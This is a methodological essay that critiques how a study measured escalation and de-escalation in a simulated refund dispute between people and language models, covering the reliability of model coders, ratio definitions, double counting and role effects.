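People can label messages directly with these codes, at least in simpler conditions. Two members of Shaikh and colleagues' team coded the messages from the live conflicts in their user study and reached a kappa of 0.74. They gave each message one primary code, which avoids disagreements about where segments begin and end. In *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025), a study of messages between players of a strategy board game, three experts labelled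 128 messages for eight tactics. Their average agreement was 0.678 on AC1, another statistic designed for unbalanced labels. That is lower than every A-Kappa value in the jersey study, though the statistics and the tactics differ.

### Clear examples and real conversations

Kwon and colleagues describe their accuracy as comparable to the 82% that Shaikh and colleagues reported for Rehearsal, but the tests were very different. For each of 100 messages, Shaikh and colleagues drew a code at random and had one of two team members write the message to fit it. They then checked whether GPT-4 could identify the code. People who set out to write a threat usually write an obvious one, so this test was probably easier than coding real disputes.

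While developing an AI coder for negotiation research, Friedman and colleagues found that Anthropic's Claude 2 assigned the intended code to 96% of sentences written as clear examples, but matched human codes only 30% of the time on four real transcripts. They then switched to a 13-code scheme and put five human-coded transcripts in the prompt, which raised the match rate to 70%. With a newer model and further adjustments, the rate reached 73%, but it fell to 65% on transcripts from other simulated negotiations. At the Program on Negotiation's *AI Summit*, Friedman reported a 75% match rate for a second version.

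Some of the remaining mismatches were human errors. Friedman and colleagues gave new coders 100 cases in which the model and the original human coder disagreed, without revealing the source of each code. The new coders preferred the model's code 68% of the time. From this, the researchers estimated the model's real accuracy on the familiar negotiation at 91%. By this standard, 81% on real KODIS dialogues is respectable, and arguably a better result than Rehearsal's 82%.

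### Applying the coder to model dialogues

The 25 dialogues were all between people, but most of the dialogues that GPT-4o coded came from models. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that they validated only part of the coding. Model text may be easier to code because it is more grammatical than human chat, or harder because its sentences often serve several purposes at once.

Research on other kinds of model text suggests that reliable coding depends on both the distinction being coded and the coder. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examines how models respond when users disagree with them. On one set of codes, a language model agreed with a human expert about as well as two experts agreed with each other (kappa of 0.52 and 0.54). These distinctions seem to have been difficult to code, so a better model might not improve agreement much.

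Different coders can also produce very different rates from the same dialogues. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026) checked this on 40 rounds of negotiation between models. Human annotators found that an agent had withdrawn from coordination in 42.5% of rounds. Gemini 3.1 Pro found this in 20%, and Claude Opus 4.6, with more specialised instructions, found it in 47.5%. For another label, abandoning an agreement, Gemini's rate (22.5%) was close to the human rate (20%). A coder that works well for one behaviour may therefore miss half the cases of another.

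GPT-4o also coded dialogues by GPT-4o mini, a smaller model from the same company, and might code that model's phrasing differently from Claude's or Gemini's. *Same violence, different answer* (2026), a study of how AI systems respond to questions about coercive control, had a similar overlap between coders and the systems under study. Human coding confirmed the results for the two overlapping systems, but every sampled reply from them had received the same code, so this was an easy case.

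Using several models as coders would not fully solve these problems, because models can agree with each other due to a shared bias. In *Rolling With Resistance* (2026), a study of counselling dialogues, two automatic judges agreed well about one quality of a reply (weighted kappa of 0.728), while three people with counselling training barely agreed (0.13).

Baranski, Cooper and Lee (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Coders of Communication Content in Economic Experiments?*, propose a more useful standard: a model's codes should differ from human codes no more than two sets of human codes differ from each other, and a study should reach the same conclusions with human or model codes. Across three experiments, average kappa was 0.750 between models and people, and 0.682 between the new and original human codings. The studies' main conclusions also held when models did the coding. But the models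 misread shorthand that participants had invented, so Baranski, Cooper and Lee recommend having people code part of any new dataset to find such errors. For the jersey dispute, people would code some human and model dialogues without seeing GPT-4o's answers, then recalculate the ratios.

### How coding errors change a rate

Errors do not simply add noise that averages out over many dialogues. Suppose a coder detects 80% of truly competitive replies (its sensitivity) and wrongly labels 5% of non-competitive replies as competitive (its false-positive rate). These figures are illustrative, since F1 scores do not determine either one. The rate that researchers observe will be:

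observed rate = 0.80 × true rate + 0.05 × (1 − true rate)

A speaker who never escalates has an observed escalation ratio of 5%. A true ratio of 10% is observed as 12.5%, and a true ratio of 30% as 27.5%, so a real difference of 20 percentage points between two speakers shrinks to 15.

Coding errors are more likely to distort the comparison between people and models if the error rates differ between the two. Suppose both escalate in 10% of replies and the coder detects 80% of those escalations, but it wrongly labels 5% of calm human replies and 15% of calm model replies as escalations. People would then appear to escalate 12.5% of the time and models 21.5%. Longer turns could produce such a difference. If one competitive segment makes a whole turn competitive, and each calm segment independently has a 5% chance of being mislabeled, a calm turn with three segments has about a 14% chance of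 being labeled competitive.

These calculations assume that the coder reads the partner's turns perfectly, but errors there distort both ratios further, because each depends on whether the partner's preceding turn was competitive. In one hypothetical dialogue, 30 of the partner's 100 turns are competitive, and the speaker answers 40% of those calmly and 10% of the other 70 competitively. If the coder makes the same errors on both speakers' turns, the measured escalation ratio is about 16% instead of 10%, and the de-escalation ratio about 55% instead of 40%. The escalation ratio rises partly because a competitive reply to a threat that the coder missed looks unprovoked. The de-escalation ratio rises mainly because the coder mistakes some competitive replies for calm ones.

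Researchers could correct for much of the coding error if they knew the error rates for human utterances and for each model's utterances. Until someone measures those rates, a difference of a few percentage points between people and a model could come from the coding alone.

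## From codes to escalation and de-escalation ratios

Kwon and colleagues calculate an escalation ratio for each speaker in a dialogue by counting pairs of turns, each made up of one speaker's message and the other's reply. They also calculate a de-escalation ratio and two broader measures. The results depend on how researchers count a reply that contains both an offer and a threat, and readers can easily misread them if they don't know how competitive the speaker is in general.

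### The four measures

In the table, the speaker is the person or model whose behaviour the ratio describes, and the partner is the other one.

| Measure | What is counted | Divided by |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy ratio | The speaker's moves of one type | All the speaker's moves |
| Reciprocity | The partner's turns of one type that the speaker answers in kind | All the partner's turns of that type |
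| Escalation ratio | The partner's non-competitive turns that the speaker answers competitively | All the partner's non-competitive turns |
| De-escalation ratio | The partner's competitive turns that the speaker answers non-competitively | All the partner's competitive turns |

Kwon and colleagues calculate the strategy ratio and reciprocity separately for competitive and cooperative moves. Non-competitive moves can be cooperative, neutral or residual, so a seller who answers a proposal with a statement of fact has neither escalated nor reciprocated.

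Only the strategy ratio uses the speaker's own moves as its denominator. A seller who makes a single threat in a long dialogue has a low competitive strategy ratio, but if that threat answered the buyer's only calm message, the seller's escalation ratio is 100%.

Simple frequencies still help predict outcomes. *Talking it through* (Adair and Loewenstein, 2013), a review of research on sequences in negotiation, cites a meta-analysis of 28 studies in which frequent information sharing and problem-solving predicted high joint gains, and frequent contending predicted low ones. Adair and Loewenstein argue that the order of moves also matters, since negotiators who use the same tactics equally often may coordinate them differently.

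The published strategy ratios may count both speakers' moves together, although the formula requires only one speaker's. Kwon and colleagues used regression to estimate how the ratio changes with the speaker's traits and the partner's. In the human data, the coefficients for the competitive ratio are 1.74 for the speaker's extraversion and 1.80 for the partner's, and −1.61 and −1.78 for conscientiousness. The speaker's and partner's coefficients are also similar for the other traits, and in the results for all three models. This pattern would appear if the buyer and seller in each dialogue had the same ratio. The escalation and de-escalation results don't show this similarity, so the problem probably does not affect them.

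### A worked example

Suppose a buyer writes ten messages, six non-competitive and four competitive. The seller answers each one, and each reply belongs to exactly one group.

| Buyer's message | Competitive reply | Non-competitive reply | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competitive | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Competitive | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 7 | 10 |

The seller's ratios are:

escalation = 2 / 6 = 33%

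de-escalation = 3 / 4 = 75%

competitive reciprocity = 1 / 4 = 25%

The seller's competitive strategy ratio is 3 / 10, or 30%, if each turn counts as one move. The de-escalation and competitive reciprocity ratios add up to 100% because both are calculated over the same four competitive messages, and the seller answers each one either competitively or not.

The escalation and de-escalation ratios are not linked in this way because they describe replies to different messages. Both can be high, for example when a speaker provokes a calm partner but backs down when threatened.

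### Replies that count twice

Turns often belong to more than one group. In the example dialogue in Kwon and colleagues' published paper, the buyer alleges fraud and requests a refund in a single turn, which is coded as Facts, Power and Proposal. The formulas count turns "using strategy X", and by that wording this turn is both competitive and non-competitive.

Suppose that one of the seller's three calm replies in the worked example also contains a threat, such as an offer of a partial refund followed by a warning to report the buyer. If the reply counts both ways, de-escalation stays at 75% but competitive reciprocity rises to 2 / 4, or 50%. The two ratios now add up to 125%. In general:

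de-escalation + competitive reciprocity = 100% + share of competitive turns that receive a mixed reply

The published regressions suggest that something like this happened. If the two ratios added up to 100% for every speaker, any increase in one would be an equal decrease in the other. A linear regression on the same speakers would then give each predictor exactly opposite coefficients, however noisy the data. The role coefficients, which measure the difference between buyers and sellers, are not opposite:

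| Dialogues | Competitive reciprocity | De-escalation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | +13.28 | −7.57 | +5.71 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | +9.44 | −1.05 | +8.39 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +7.75 | −19.33 | −11.58 |
| People | +8.36 | +0.44 | +8.80 |

Each sum should be zero. The figures come from the study's supplement. The main text gives Claude's reciprocity coefficient as 13.20, which would make the mismatch larger.

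The intercepts, which are the predicted values when every trait score is zero, should add up to 100 for each set of dialogues. They add up to 122 for GPT-4o mini, 130 for Claude, 51 for Gemini and 142 for people. Nobody scores zero on the usual five-point personality scale, so the human intercepts do not describe a real pair. But if the human scores were on that scale, the equations predict that two people who score 3.5 on every trait would have a competitive reciprocity of about 38% and a de-escalation of about 91%, averaged over the two roles. The total is about 130%.

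If double counting is the only cause, the sums in the table also show which role gives more mixed replies. Kwon and colleagues coded buyers as −1 and sellers as +1, so the gap between the roles is twice the coefficient. Among humans, the share of a partner's competitive turns that get a mixed reply would be about 18 percentage points higher for sellers than for buyers. For Gemini, it would be 23 points higher for buyers.

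Missing data is another possible cause. Kwon and colleagues removed missing values from each analysis. A ratio with a zero denominator would be missing from both regressions, so their results would still mirror each other. But the software might have recorded a type of reply that never occurred as missing instead of zero. Speakers who never answered a threat with a threat would then drop out of the reciprocity figures but remain in the de-escalation figures, which could push the average total above 100%.

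A competitive turn that nobody answers may have the opposite effect, making the two ratios add up to less than 100%. If one side makes a threat and the other walks away without writing anything, the threat may count in both denominators but neither numerator. This might matter most for Gemini, whose dialogues in the team's 2025 study often ended with one side walking away.

Double counting fits the formulas, the printed example and most of the numbers, but it remains an inference until someone checks the study's code or recounts the replies.

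Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing a rule for mixed turns in advance. The simplest is to call a turn competitive if any part of it is. The ratios then add up to 100%, but a threat followed by an offer counts the same as a threat alone. This loses an important distinction, since Brett and colleagues found in 1998 that competitive replies lost much of their escalating effect when combined with other content. A separate category for mixed replies would preserve it. In the modified example, the seller would answer 50% of the buyer's competitive messages calmly, 25% competitively and 25% with a mixture of the two.

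An older method, which William Donohue developed in the 1980s, codes each utterance both as a response to the previous speaker and as a cue for the next. Adair and Loewenstein give the example of a negotiator who shouts "Don't threaten me" and adds that there are plenty of other options. The utterance is a defending response to the partner's threat and an attacking cue. With this method, a message in the jersey dispute that begins with an apology and ends with an accusation could count as a calm response but a competitive cue.

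### The speaker's usual level of competitiveness

A speaker can have a high de-escalation ratio without calming down in response to threats. Suppose a seller chooses replies without reading the buyer's messages, and 30% of the replies are competitive. On average, the seller will reply competitively to 30% of the buyer's calm messages, which gives an escalation ratio of 30%, and non-competitively to 70% of the buyer's competitive messages, which gives a de-escalation ratio of 70%.

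To separate responsiveness from this base rate, researchers can compare how often the speaker is competitive after each kind of message:

responsiveness = P(competitive reply after a competitive turn) − P(competitive reply after a non-competitive turn)

Subtracting the escalation ratio from competitive reciprocity gives a score that is zero for the seller who ignores the buyer and positive for a speaker who becomes more competitive when the partner does. A speaker who always matches the partner scores 100 percentage points, and one who always does the opposite of the partner scores −100.

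The formula follows from splitting up the speaker's overall rate of competitive replies. Let *c* be competitive reciprocity, *e* the escalation ratio, and *q* the share of the partner's turns that are competitive. The overall rate *p* is a weighted average:

p = q × c + (1 − q) × e

Subtracting *p* from *c* shows how far the speaker's replies to competitive turns depart from the overall rate:

c − p = (1 − q) × (c − e)

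This departure shrinks as the partner becomes more competitive, because the overall rate then comes mostly from replies to competitive turns. The difference *c* − *e* does not shrink this way, so it is better for comparing speakers whose partners behave differently.

In the original worked example, *c* is 25% and *e* is 33%, so responsiveness is about −8 percentage points. The seller was slightly less competitive after the buyer's competitive messages than after the calm ones. The de-escalation ratio is 75%, only slightly above the 70% expected from a seller who had the same overall rate of competitive replies but ignored the buyer. That seller would answer an average of 1.2 of the four competitive messages competitively, while the real seller answered one that way.

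The correction can also separate speakers with identical de-escalation ratios. Suppose two models each answer 60% of competitive turns calmly, but one escalates after 10% of calm turns and the other after 40%. The first has a responsiveness of 30 points, because it replies competitively to 40% of competitive turns and 10% of calm ones. The second scores zero because its rate is 40% in both cases. An operator could make the second model calmer only by changing its general manner, while the first might need changes only in how it responds to angry customers.

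Double counting complicates the correction, because researchers who lack a figure for competitive reciprocity cannot reliably calculate it as 100% minus de-escalation. For the two people who score 3.5 on every trait, the published equation predicts an escalation ratio of about 25%. Subtracting this from the predicted reciprocity of 38% gives a responsiveness of +13 points. Replacing the 38% with 9%, which is 100% minus the predicted de-escalation of 91%, gives −16 points.

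If mixed replies cause the discrepancy, the positive figure is better because it treats mixed replies as competitive after both calm and competitive turns, while the negative figure includes them only after calm turns.

Even a correctly calculated difference does not prove that the partner's message caused the reply, because both sides may become competitive at the same stage of a dispute for other reasons. Suppose each speaker makes competitive moves in 60% of turns in the first half of a dialogue and 10% in the second half, regardless of what the other says. Over the whole dialogue, each speaker would still answer about 53% of competitive turns competitively and about 25% of calm ones, a gap of about 27 points that would look like responsiveness.

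Real negotiations do change in this way. *The Negotiation Dance*, a study of 236 pairs of negotiators from seven countries and Hong Kong, divided each negotiation into four stages and found that the pattern of moves and replies varied between stages. A ratio for a whole dialogue averages over these changes. Calculating responsiveness within each stage would help, as long as each stage has enough turns.

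### Sequences in human negotiations

Researchers studying human negotiations faced the same problem long before language models. In lag-sequential analysis, they count how often one kind of move follows another and compare that with the count expected from the moves' overall frequencies. The lag is the number of turns from the first move to the second. Kwon and colleagues look only at a lag of one, the immediate reply. With a lag of three, researchers can check whether a threat is still associated with a competitive move in the other speaker's second turn after it.

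Much of this research divides tactics into integrative ones, which help the parties find a solution that benefits both, and distributive ones, which claim value for one side. Linda Putnam and Tricia Jones, who published an influential study of reciprocity in 1982, developed a scheme with 21 codes for what bargainers say. In a chapter that cites their work, Adair and Loewenstein write that replies in kind indicate that both negotiators are focused either on joint solutions or on their own gains. They also report that reciprocated integrative tactics predict agreements that create value, while reciprocated distributive tactics predict poorer agreements or none.

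In *Tactical Behavior and Negotiation Outcomes*, Weingart, Thompson and colleagues (1990) found that negotiators matched both kinds of tactics. Pairs who reached highly integrative agreements matched tactics differently from less efficient pairs, including in how they reciprocated integrative behaviour.

These findings support measuring replies as well as frequencies, but they do not apply directly to the jersey dispute. Many researchers treat an offer on a single issue as distributive, because the speaker is usually claiming something. They would probably code "At least give me a refund" as distributive, but Kwon and colleagues code it as a proposal, and so as cooperative. Adair and Loewenstein point out that a series of single-issue offers can lead to an integrative agreement, so specialists disagree about how to classify such offers.

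A Markov chain is a more general way to describe sequences. *Markov Chain Models of Communication Processes in Negotiation* (Smith, Olekalns and Weingart, 2005) describes how these models represent a conversation as a series of transitions between states. In the simplest version, the probability of the next state depends only on the current one. With two states, competitive and non-competitive, the escalation and de-escalation ratios are the probabilities of switching between them.

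The chain shows how the two ratios would work together if both speakers had the same ones. In the long run, switches to competitive talk must be as common as switches back. If *s* is the share of turns that are competitive, *e* the escalation ratio and *d* the de-escalation ratio, then:

(1 − s) × e = s × d, so s = e / (e + d)

The escalation ratio determines how often calm talk turns competitive, and the de-escalation ratio, *d*, determines how long it stays that way, which is 1 / *d* turns on average. With the worked example's escalation ratio of 33% and de-escalation ratio of 75%, about 31% of turns would be competitive, in runs averaging about 1.3 turns. If de-escalation fell to 25% while escalation stayed the same, 57% of turns would be competitive and the average run would last four turns.

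The current turn may not be enough to predict the next one. Weingart and colleagues (1999), in *Knowledge and the sequential processes of negotiation*, analysed 90 pairs negotiating a joint venture, half of whom had received information about negotiation tactics. The best-fitting model was a second-order chain, in which each move depends on the two before it. Negotiators in both groups responded in kind to integrative and distributive tactics. Informed negotiators were more likely than the others to reciprocate integrative behaviour, but only if their partner had reciprocated their own previous integrative behaviour.

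A second-order model of the jersey dispute would distinguish a buyer who threatens after a calm message from one who threatens after being threatened. The seller might answer the unprovoked threat calmly and the retaliation with another threat, or the reverse. A single de-escalation ratio averages the two cases. Two language models could therefore have the same ratio but respond differently in each case, which might determine whether an argument ends after one exchange of threats or continues.

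### Delayed retaliation

The immediate reply can also be misleading when a speaker retaliates later. Suppose a buyer threatens to post more bad reviews, the seller offers to check the listing, and the buyer agrees to wait. The seller then calls the buyer a liar and threatens to contact other shops. The seller's first reply counts as de-escalation and the second as escalation. If the second reply was delayed retaliation for the original threat, the seller's response to a single threat has raised both ratios.

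*Foundations and Evidence for an Interaction-Based Approach to Conflict Negotiation* analysed 9 hostage negotiations and 20 divorce mediations. Accurately predicting what negotiators would do next required sequences of at most four moves: a cue, a response, another cue and another response. In these conflicts, the previous message alone left out useful information, but researchers did not need the entire history. People used only a small proportion of the responses available to them, and that proportion fell rapidly as the sequences grew longer.

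Text chat about a jersey may work differently from either setting, but Kwon and colleagues could test for delayed effects in their existing dialogues by checking whether a threat predicts competitive moves two or more exchanges later.

### From appeals to rules to threats

Because there are only two groups, the ratios also miss changes within competitive talk. Suppose a seller cites the no-refund policy and the buyer responds by threatening to post more bad reviews. Like the seller's larger threat in the jersey quarrel, this counts as competitive reciprocity, not escalation. If the seller then cites the policy again, that also counts as reciprocity, even though the argument has become milder.

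Adair and Loewenstein call a sequence reciprocal when the reply matches the partner's exact tactic, and complementary when the reply uses a different tactic with the same focus. Competitive reciprocity in the 2026 study combines the two. The study's supplement also reports reciprocity for individual codes, including how role and personality affect the tendency to answer Rights with Rights or Power with Power, but not how often speakers move from Rights to Power.

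A table of transitions with three states (non-competitive, Rights and Power) would show this:

| Partner's turn | Non-competitive reply | Rights reply | Power reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-competitive | Calm continues | Escalation | Escalation |
| Rights | De-escalation | Reciprocity | Reciprocity, but a step towards threats |
| Power | De-escalation | Reciprocity, but a step away from threats | Reciprocity |

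The table would also distinguish a speaker who escalates by quoting a policy from one who escalates with threats. This matters for customer service, where a shop may want its agent to explain the rules but never to threaten a customer. But the table would require estimating six probabilities, instead of two, from the same number of messages.

### Short dialogues and calm partners

Even the two-group ratios are calculated from few messages. Human dialogues in the team's 2025 study averaged 5.5 rounds, so each person wrote roughly five or six turns. If the partner writes only one competitive turn, the speaker's de-escalation ratio can only be 0% or 100%, and with two it can also be 50%.

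The worked example has more data than this, but its ratios are still very uncertain. If each reply is an independent sample of the seller's habits, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 30% to 95% for the de-escalation ratio of 75%, and 10% to 70% for the escalation ratio of 33%. If one more of the seller's replies to competitive messages had been competitive, responsiveness would have been +17 points instead of −8, so the example gives almost no evidence about whether the seller reacts to threats.

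Combining many dialogues reduces the uncertainty, but the result depends on how they are combined. If one seller answers its only competitive message calmly and another answers three of nine calmly, their de-escalation ratios are 100% and 33%, which average 67%. Together, though, they answered four of ten competitive messages calmly, or 40%. The average describes the typical seller, while the pooled figure describes the typical reply. Kwon and colleagues' regressions give each speaker's ratio equal weight, so a ratio based on one message counts as much as a ratio based on ten.

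If the partner makes no competitive turns, the speaker has no de-escalation ratio, because the denominator is zero. This could be common. If each of a partner's five turns has an independent 10% chance of being competitive, the chance that none is competitive is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so more than half of speakers would drop out of the analysis. At a 20% chance per turn, about a third would still drop out.

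The remaining speakers are not a random sample, because their partners became competitive at least once. A speaker who keeps the partner calm from the beginning may be the most skilled at preventing conflict, but is left out of the average de-escalation ratio. If two copies of a model rarely threaten each other, that model's ratio comes from its few heated dialogues. Comparing that ratio with the human one may then mean comparing different kinds of dispute, even though every dialogue is about the same jersey.

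The study's results for individual codes show this problem. Gemini never used Positive Expectations or Procedural remarks, so the study marks reciprocity for those codes as not available. Claude did use Positive Expectations, but the estimates for reciprocating them are too imprecise to be useful. The role coefficient of 9.79 corresponds to a gap of nearly 20 points between buyers and sellers, but its p-value is .635, meaning that a gap at least that large would often appear by chance if the roles did not differ.

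Reporting the number of messages behind each ratio would show readers which comparisons have enough data. Researchers could also treat each reply as an observation in a logistic regression, which estimates the probability of a yes-or-no result. The model would predict whether a reply is competitive from the partner's previous turn, the speaker's role and the stage of the dialogue, and would account for correlation between replies in the same dyad. Long, heated dialogues would contribute more information than short ones. Calm dialogues, which drop out of the ratios when nobody makes a threat, would still help to estimate how often speakers escalate.

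## How often people and models escalate, by role

In the jersey dispute, GPT-4o mini escalated far more often than people, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash escalated less often. Sellers escalated more than buyers in all four groups. The gap between human sellers and buyers was wider than the gap between people and either Claude or Gemini.

### The overall ratios

Kwon and colleagues give the average ratios only as labels on a bar chart, without margins of error:

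| Speakers | Escalation | De-escalation | Competitive reciprocity | Cooperative reciprocity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 41.7% | 86.0% | 48.8% | 88.5% |
| People | 22.7% | 89.3% | 34.8% | 69.2% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.5% | 68.8% | 26.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 10.9% | 98.2% | 13.1% | 89.8% |

The prompt's rules on trade-offs may partly explain the low escalation ratios of Claude and Gemini, but GPT-4o mini had the same rules and still escalated nearly twice as often as people.

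The de-escalation column is harder to interpret because some replies mix calm and competitive content. GPT-4o mini's rates of de-escalation and competitive reciprocity add up to about 135%. If this is because mixed replies were counted under both, GPT-4o mini gave a mixed reply to at least 35% of its partner's competitive turns. The equivalent minimums are 24% for people and 11% for Claude.

A reply that counts as competitive cannot be purely calm, so each group's rate of competitive replies limits how often it could have replied in a purely calm way. GPT-4o mini gave purely calm replies to at most 51% of competitive turns, people to at most 65%, Gemini 69% and Claude 87%. In the published figures, Gemini de-escalates 20 percentage points less often than people, but there may be little difference between them once replies that are both calm and competitive are excluded.

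GPT-4o mini was almost as competitive after calm messages as after competitive ones, which weakens Kwon and colleagues' suggestion that it is especially sensitive to hostile cues. They based that suggestion on how often it answered competitive moves in kind. Subtracting the escalation ratio from competitive reciprocity, as in the previous section, gives a responsiveness of about 12 points for people, 10 for Gemini, 7 for GPT-4o mini and 2 for Claude. People were about 1.5 times as likely to reply competitively after a competitive turn as after a calm one, Gemini about 1.6 times, and the other two models about 1.2 times. Claude's high de-escalation ratio therefore reflects its generally calm manner more than any special response to threats.

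### The mix of moves

The same study reports how often speakers used each of the nine codes, but splits the results into five overlapping groups, one for speakers high in each Big Five trait. The groups differ little, so their averages give a fair picture of each set of dialogues:

| Code | People | GPT-4o mini | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal | 21% | 28% | 32% | 47% |
| Concession | 9% | 16% | 15% | 11% |
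| Interests | 11% | 12% | 19% | 5% |
| Positive Expectations | 3% | 5% | 1% | 0% |
| Facts | 22% | 3% | 20% | 2% |
| Procedural | 4% | 4% | 0% | 0% |
| Power | 5% | 5% | 4% | 12% |
| Rights | 8% | 14% | 4% | 2% |
| Residual | 16% | 13% | 7% | 21% |

GPT-4o mini's competitive moves were mostly appeals to rules and fairness (Rights). Kwon and colleagues write that it consistently used more Power, but their figures show it used slightly less Power than people did and far more Rights. It may therefore be the most escalatory model largely because it repeatedly cited a policy.

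Gemini shows the opposite pattern. About 14% of its moves were competitive, close to the 13% for people, but most of these were threats and accusations, which are coded as Power. More than half of people's competitive moves were coded as Rights. The escalation ratio treats the two codes alike, so Gemini appears milder than people even though it used Power more than twice as often.

The table also suggests that long turns explain part of GPT-4o mini's high escalation ratio. Its share of competitive moves was 1.4 times the human share, but its escalation ratio was 1.8 times the human ratio. Unlike the share of moves, the escalation ratio is based on whole turns, and a turn with more segments is more likely to include a competitive one. If each segment has a 19% chance of being competitive, the chance that a turn contains at least one competitive segment is 34% for two segments and 47% for three.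 Researchers could check this explanation by comparing segments per turn in the two sets of dialogues.

Kwon and colleagues conclude that Claude's mix of moves most resembles the human one, because Claude was the only model to use Facts nearly as much as people did. But GPT-4o mini was about as close overall. Matching the human proportions would mean recoding about 23% of its moves, compared with 24% of Claude's and 39% of Gemini's. GPT-4o mini used far fewer Facts than people did, while Claude differed from people by smaller amounts on more codes.

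### From facts to offers

People typically began by arguing about what had happened and moved on to what to do about it. Kwon and colleagues divided each dialogue into five stages and plotted the mix of moves in each, using speakers high in extraversion as their main example. Facts dominated the early stages of the human dialogues, then declined as Interests, Proposals and Concessions became more common. Residual remarks, such as thanks, increased at the end. Power and Rights stayed low throughout. The chart has no printed values, so it shows these trends but not exact percentages.

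The models mostly started with proposals, and they made concessions earlier and more persistently than people did. Claude came closest to the human sequence, with Facts declining while Interests and Concessions rose. Gemini relied on proposals throughout and used a lot of Power at every stage. GPT-4o mini used a wider range of moves, but its use of Rights stayed high.

In a dialogue that Kwon and colleagues published with their 2025 study, two copies of GPT-4.1 skip the factual stage of a dispute and bargain for sixteen messages without discussing what the website promised. The buyer opens by demanding a full refund and the removal of the seller's review. The seller refuses but, in the same message, suggests a partial refund in return for an apology. In the ninth message, the buyer offers to accept a partial refund if both sides remove their reviews. The seller at first insists on an apology,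 but accepts the buyer's terms seven messages after the offer.

The procedure made this difference in timing more likely, because the eight-message minimum gave people time to argue about the listing before they could submit an offer, while the models could submit one at any turn. The results don't show that models would skip arguing about the facts if they had the same waiting period and no instructions about trade-offs.

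Timing also affects the ratios. When someone starts with facts, the partner replies to several non-competitive turns before either side makes an offer. If the partner is most likely to cite a rule when refusing an offer, those early turns lower the escalation ratio. A model that opens with a demand gives the partner something to refuse right away.

### Buyers and sellers

Kwon and colleagues used regressions to estimate the effect of role while controlling for both speakers' personality traits. As before, the gap between sellers and buyers is twice the role coefficient, *B*, which is 8.25 for human escalation. Human sellers' escalation ratio is therefore about 16.5 percentage points higher than that of human buyers with the same traits and the same kind of partner.

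In the next table, each gap is the sellers' ratio minus the buyers'. The approximate figures for each role are the overall average plus *B* for sellers and minus *B* for buyers, assuming the average represents both roles equally.

| Speakers | Escalation gap | Sellers | Buyers | De-escalation gap | Sellers | Buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | +16.5 | 31% | 14% | +0.9 (not significant) | 90% | 89% |
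| GPT-4o mini | +22.4 | 53% | 30% | −15.1 | 78% | 94% |
| Claude | +13.7 | 18% | 4% | −2.1 (not significant) | 97% | 99% |
| Gemini | +6.6 | 20% | 13% | −38.7 | 49% | 88% |

Comparing models without regard to role can mislead. GPT-4o mini as a buyer escalated about as often as a human seller. Claude as a seller escalated slightly more often than a human buyer, although Claude has the lowest overall ratio and people have the second highest. A company choosing a model for customer service would want the seller's figures, since the model would speak for the shop.

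Human sellers were more competitive than human buyers in general, but not more reactive. They were more likely than buyers to reply competitively, by about the same margin whether the other party had just been calm (escalation, 16.5 points) or hostile (competitive reciprocity, about 16.7 points). Sellers and buyers still de-escalated at similar rates, apparently because sellers gave more mixed replies, which also count as de-escalation.

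Gemini's low overall de-escalation comes almost entirely from its sellers, since its buyers de-escalated about as often as people did. The sellers de-escalated after 49% of the buyers' competitive turns and responded competitively to an estimated 34% or so. The remaining turns, at least one in six, seem to have gone unanswered, perhaps because one side walked away. If so, part of the 39-point gap reflects disputes that ended rather than hostile replies.

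### Rights and Power by role

The four groups look more alike in escalation than they do in the kinds of competitive moves their sellers made. These gaps, again sellers minus buyers, are in percentage points:

| Speakers | Rights | Power |
|---|---|---|
| People | +16.6 | −2.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | +15.2 | +8.6 |
| Claude | +5.4 | +6.9 |
| Gemini | +0.9 (not significant) | +6.6 |

Human sellers appealed to rules (Rights) far more than buyers did. They made slightly fewer threats and accusations (Power), although this difference is only just significant (p = .050). In all three models, sellers used more Power than buyers. GPT-4o mini's sellers relied on Rights, as human sellers did, but Gemini's did not.

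These percentages are probably shares of turns that contain each code, not shares of all moves. If they were shares of all moves, any increase in one code would have to come from the others, so the nine role coefficients for each set of dialogues would add up to zero. GPT-4o mini's add up to −15.5. The gaps therefore show which role used a code more, but readers can't combine them with the earlier table to calculate each role's mix of moves. The study's combined competitive ratio shows no role effect in any of the four groups, probably because it counts both speakers' moves together (see the previous section).

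People and models differ more clearly in their direct replies. Model sellers were more likely than model buyers to return accusations (answer Power with Power), by about 18 points for GPT-4o mini and Claude and 25 for Gemini. Human sellers were about 5 points less likely than human buyers to do so, a difference that could easily be chance (p = .447). But human sellers were about 18 points more likely than human buyers to answer an argument about the rules with another (Rights with Rights).

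### How the scenario favours escalation by sellers

The seller can answer any calm refund request by citing the no-refund policy, which counts as escalation even when the reply is polite. The buyer has no written rule to cite, so to say that the seller did something wrong, the buyer must argue from the facts, appeal to fairness or accuse the seller of lying. This fits the human pattern, in which sellers used more Rights and buyers slightly more Power.

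The order of speaking also affects the escalation ratio. The buyer writes first, and because that message is not a reply, it cannot count as escalation however hostile it is. This omission probably hides many competitive moves, since Hale and colleagues found that human buyers generally started out angrier. For example, a buyer might open by calling the seller a crook and then send four calm messages. The seller might answer the insult calmly but later cite the no-refund policy in one of four replies to the calm messages. The seller's escalation ratio would be 25% and the buyer's 0%, even though the buyer attacked first and more harshly.

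In a human dispute of average length, the opening message makes up nearly a fifth of what the buyer writes. A simple fix would be to report separately how often that message is competitive.

Neither the policy nor the speaking order readily explains why the models' sellers used more Power. The seller's story includes accusations, such as a suspicion that the buyer is trying to extort a lower price, but human sellers read about the same suspicion. The models may have followed the story more literally, or may have reacted to their buyers' opening demands, as the seller seems to do in the Claude dialogue described earlier.

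Researchers could help separate these explanations by letting the seller write first, removing the no-refund policy, or giving the buyer a consumer protection law to cite. If sellers still escalated more, something else about the role would have to explain it. KODIS already contains some evidence on speaking order, because GPT-4 always wrote first when it replaced a missing participant, so human buyers in those conversations wrote second. But their partner was a model, so any difference between them and other buyers might not be due to speaking order alone.

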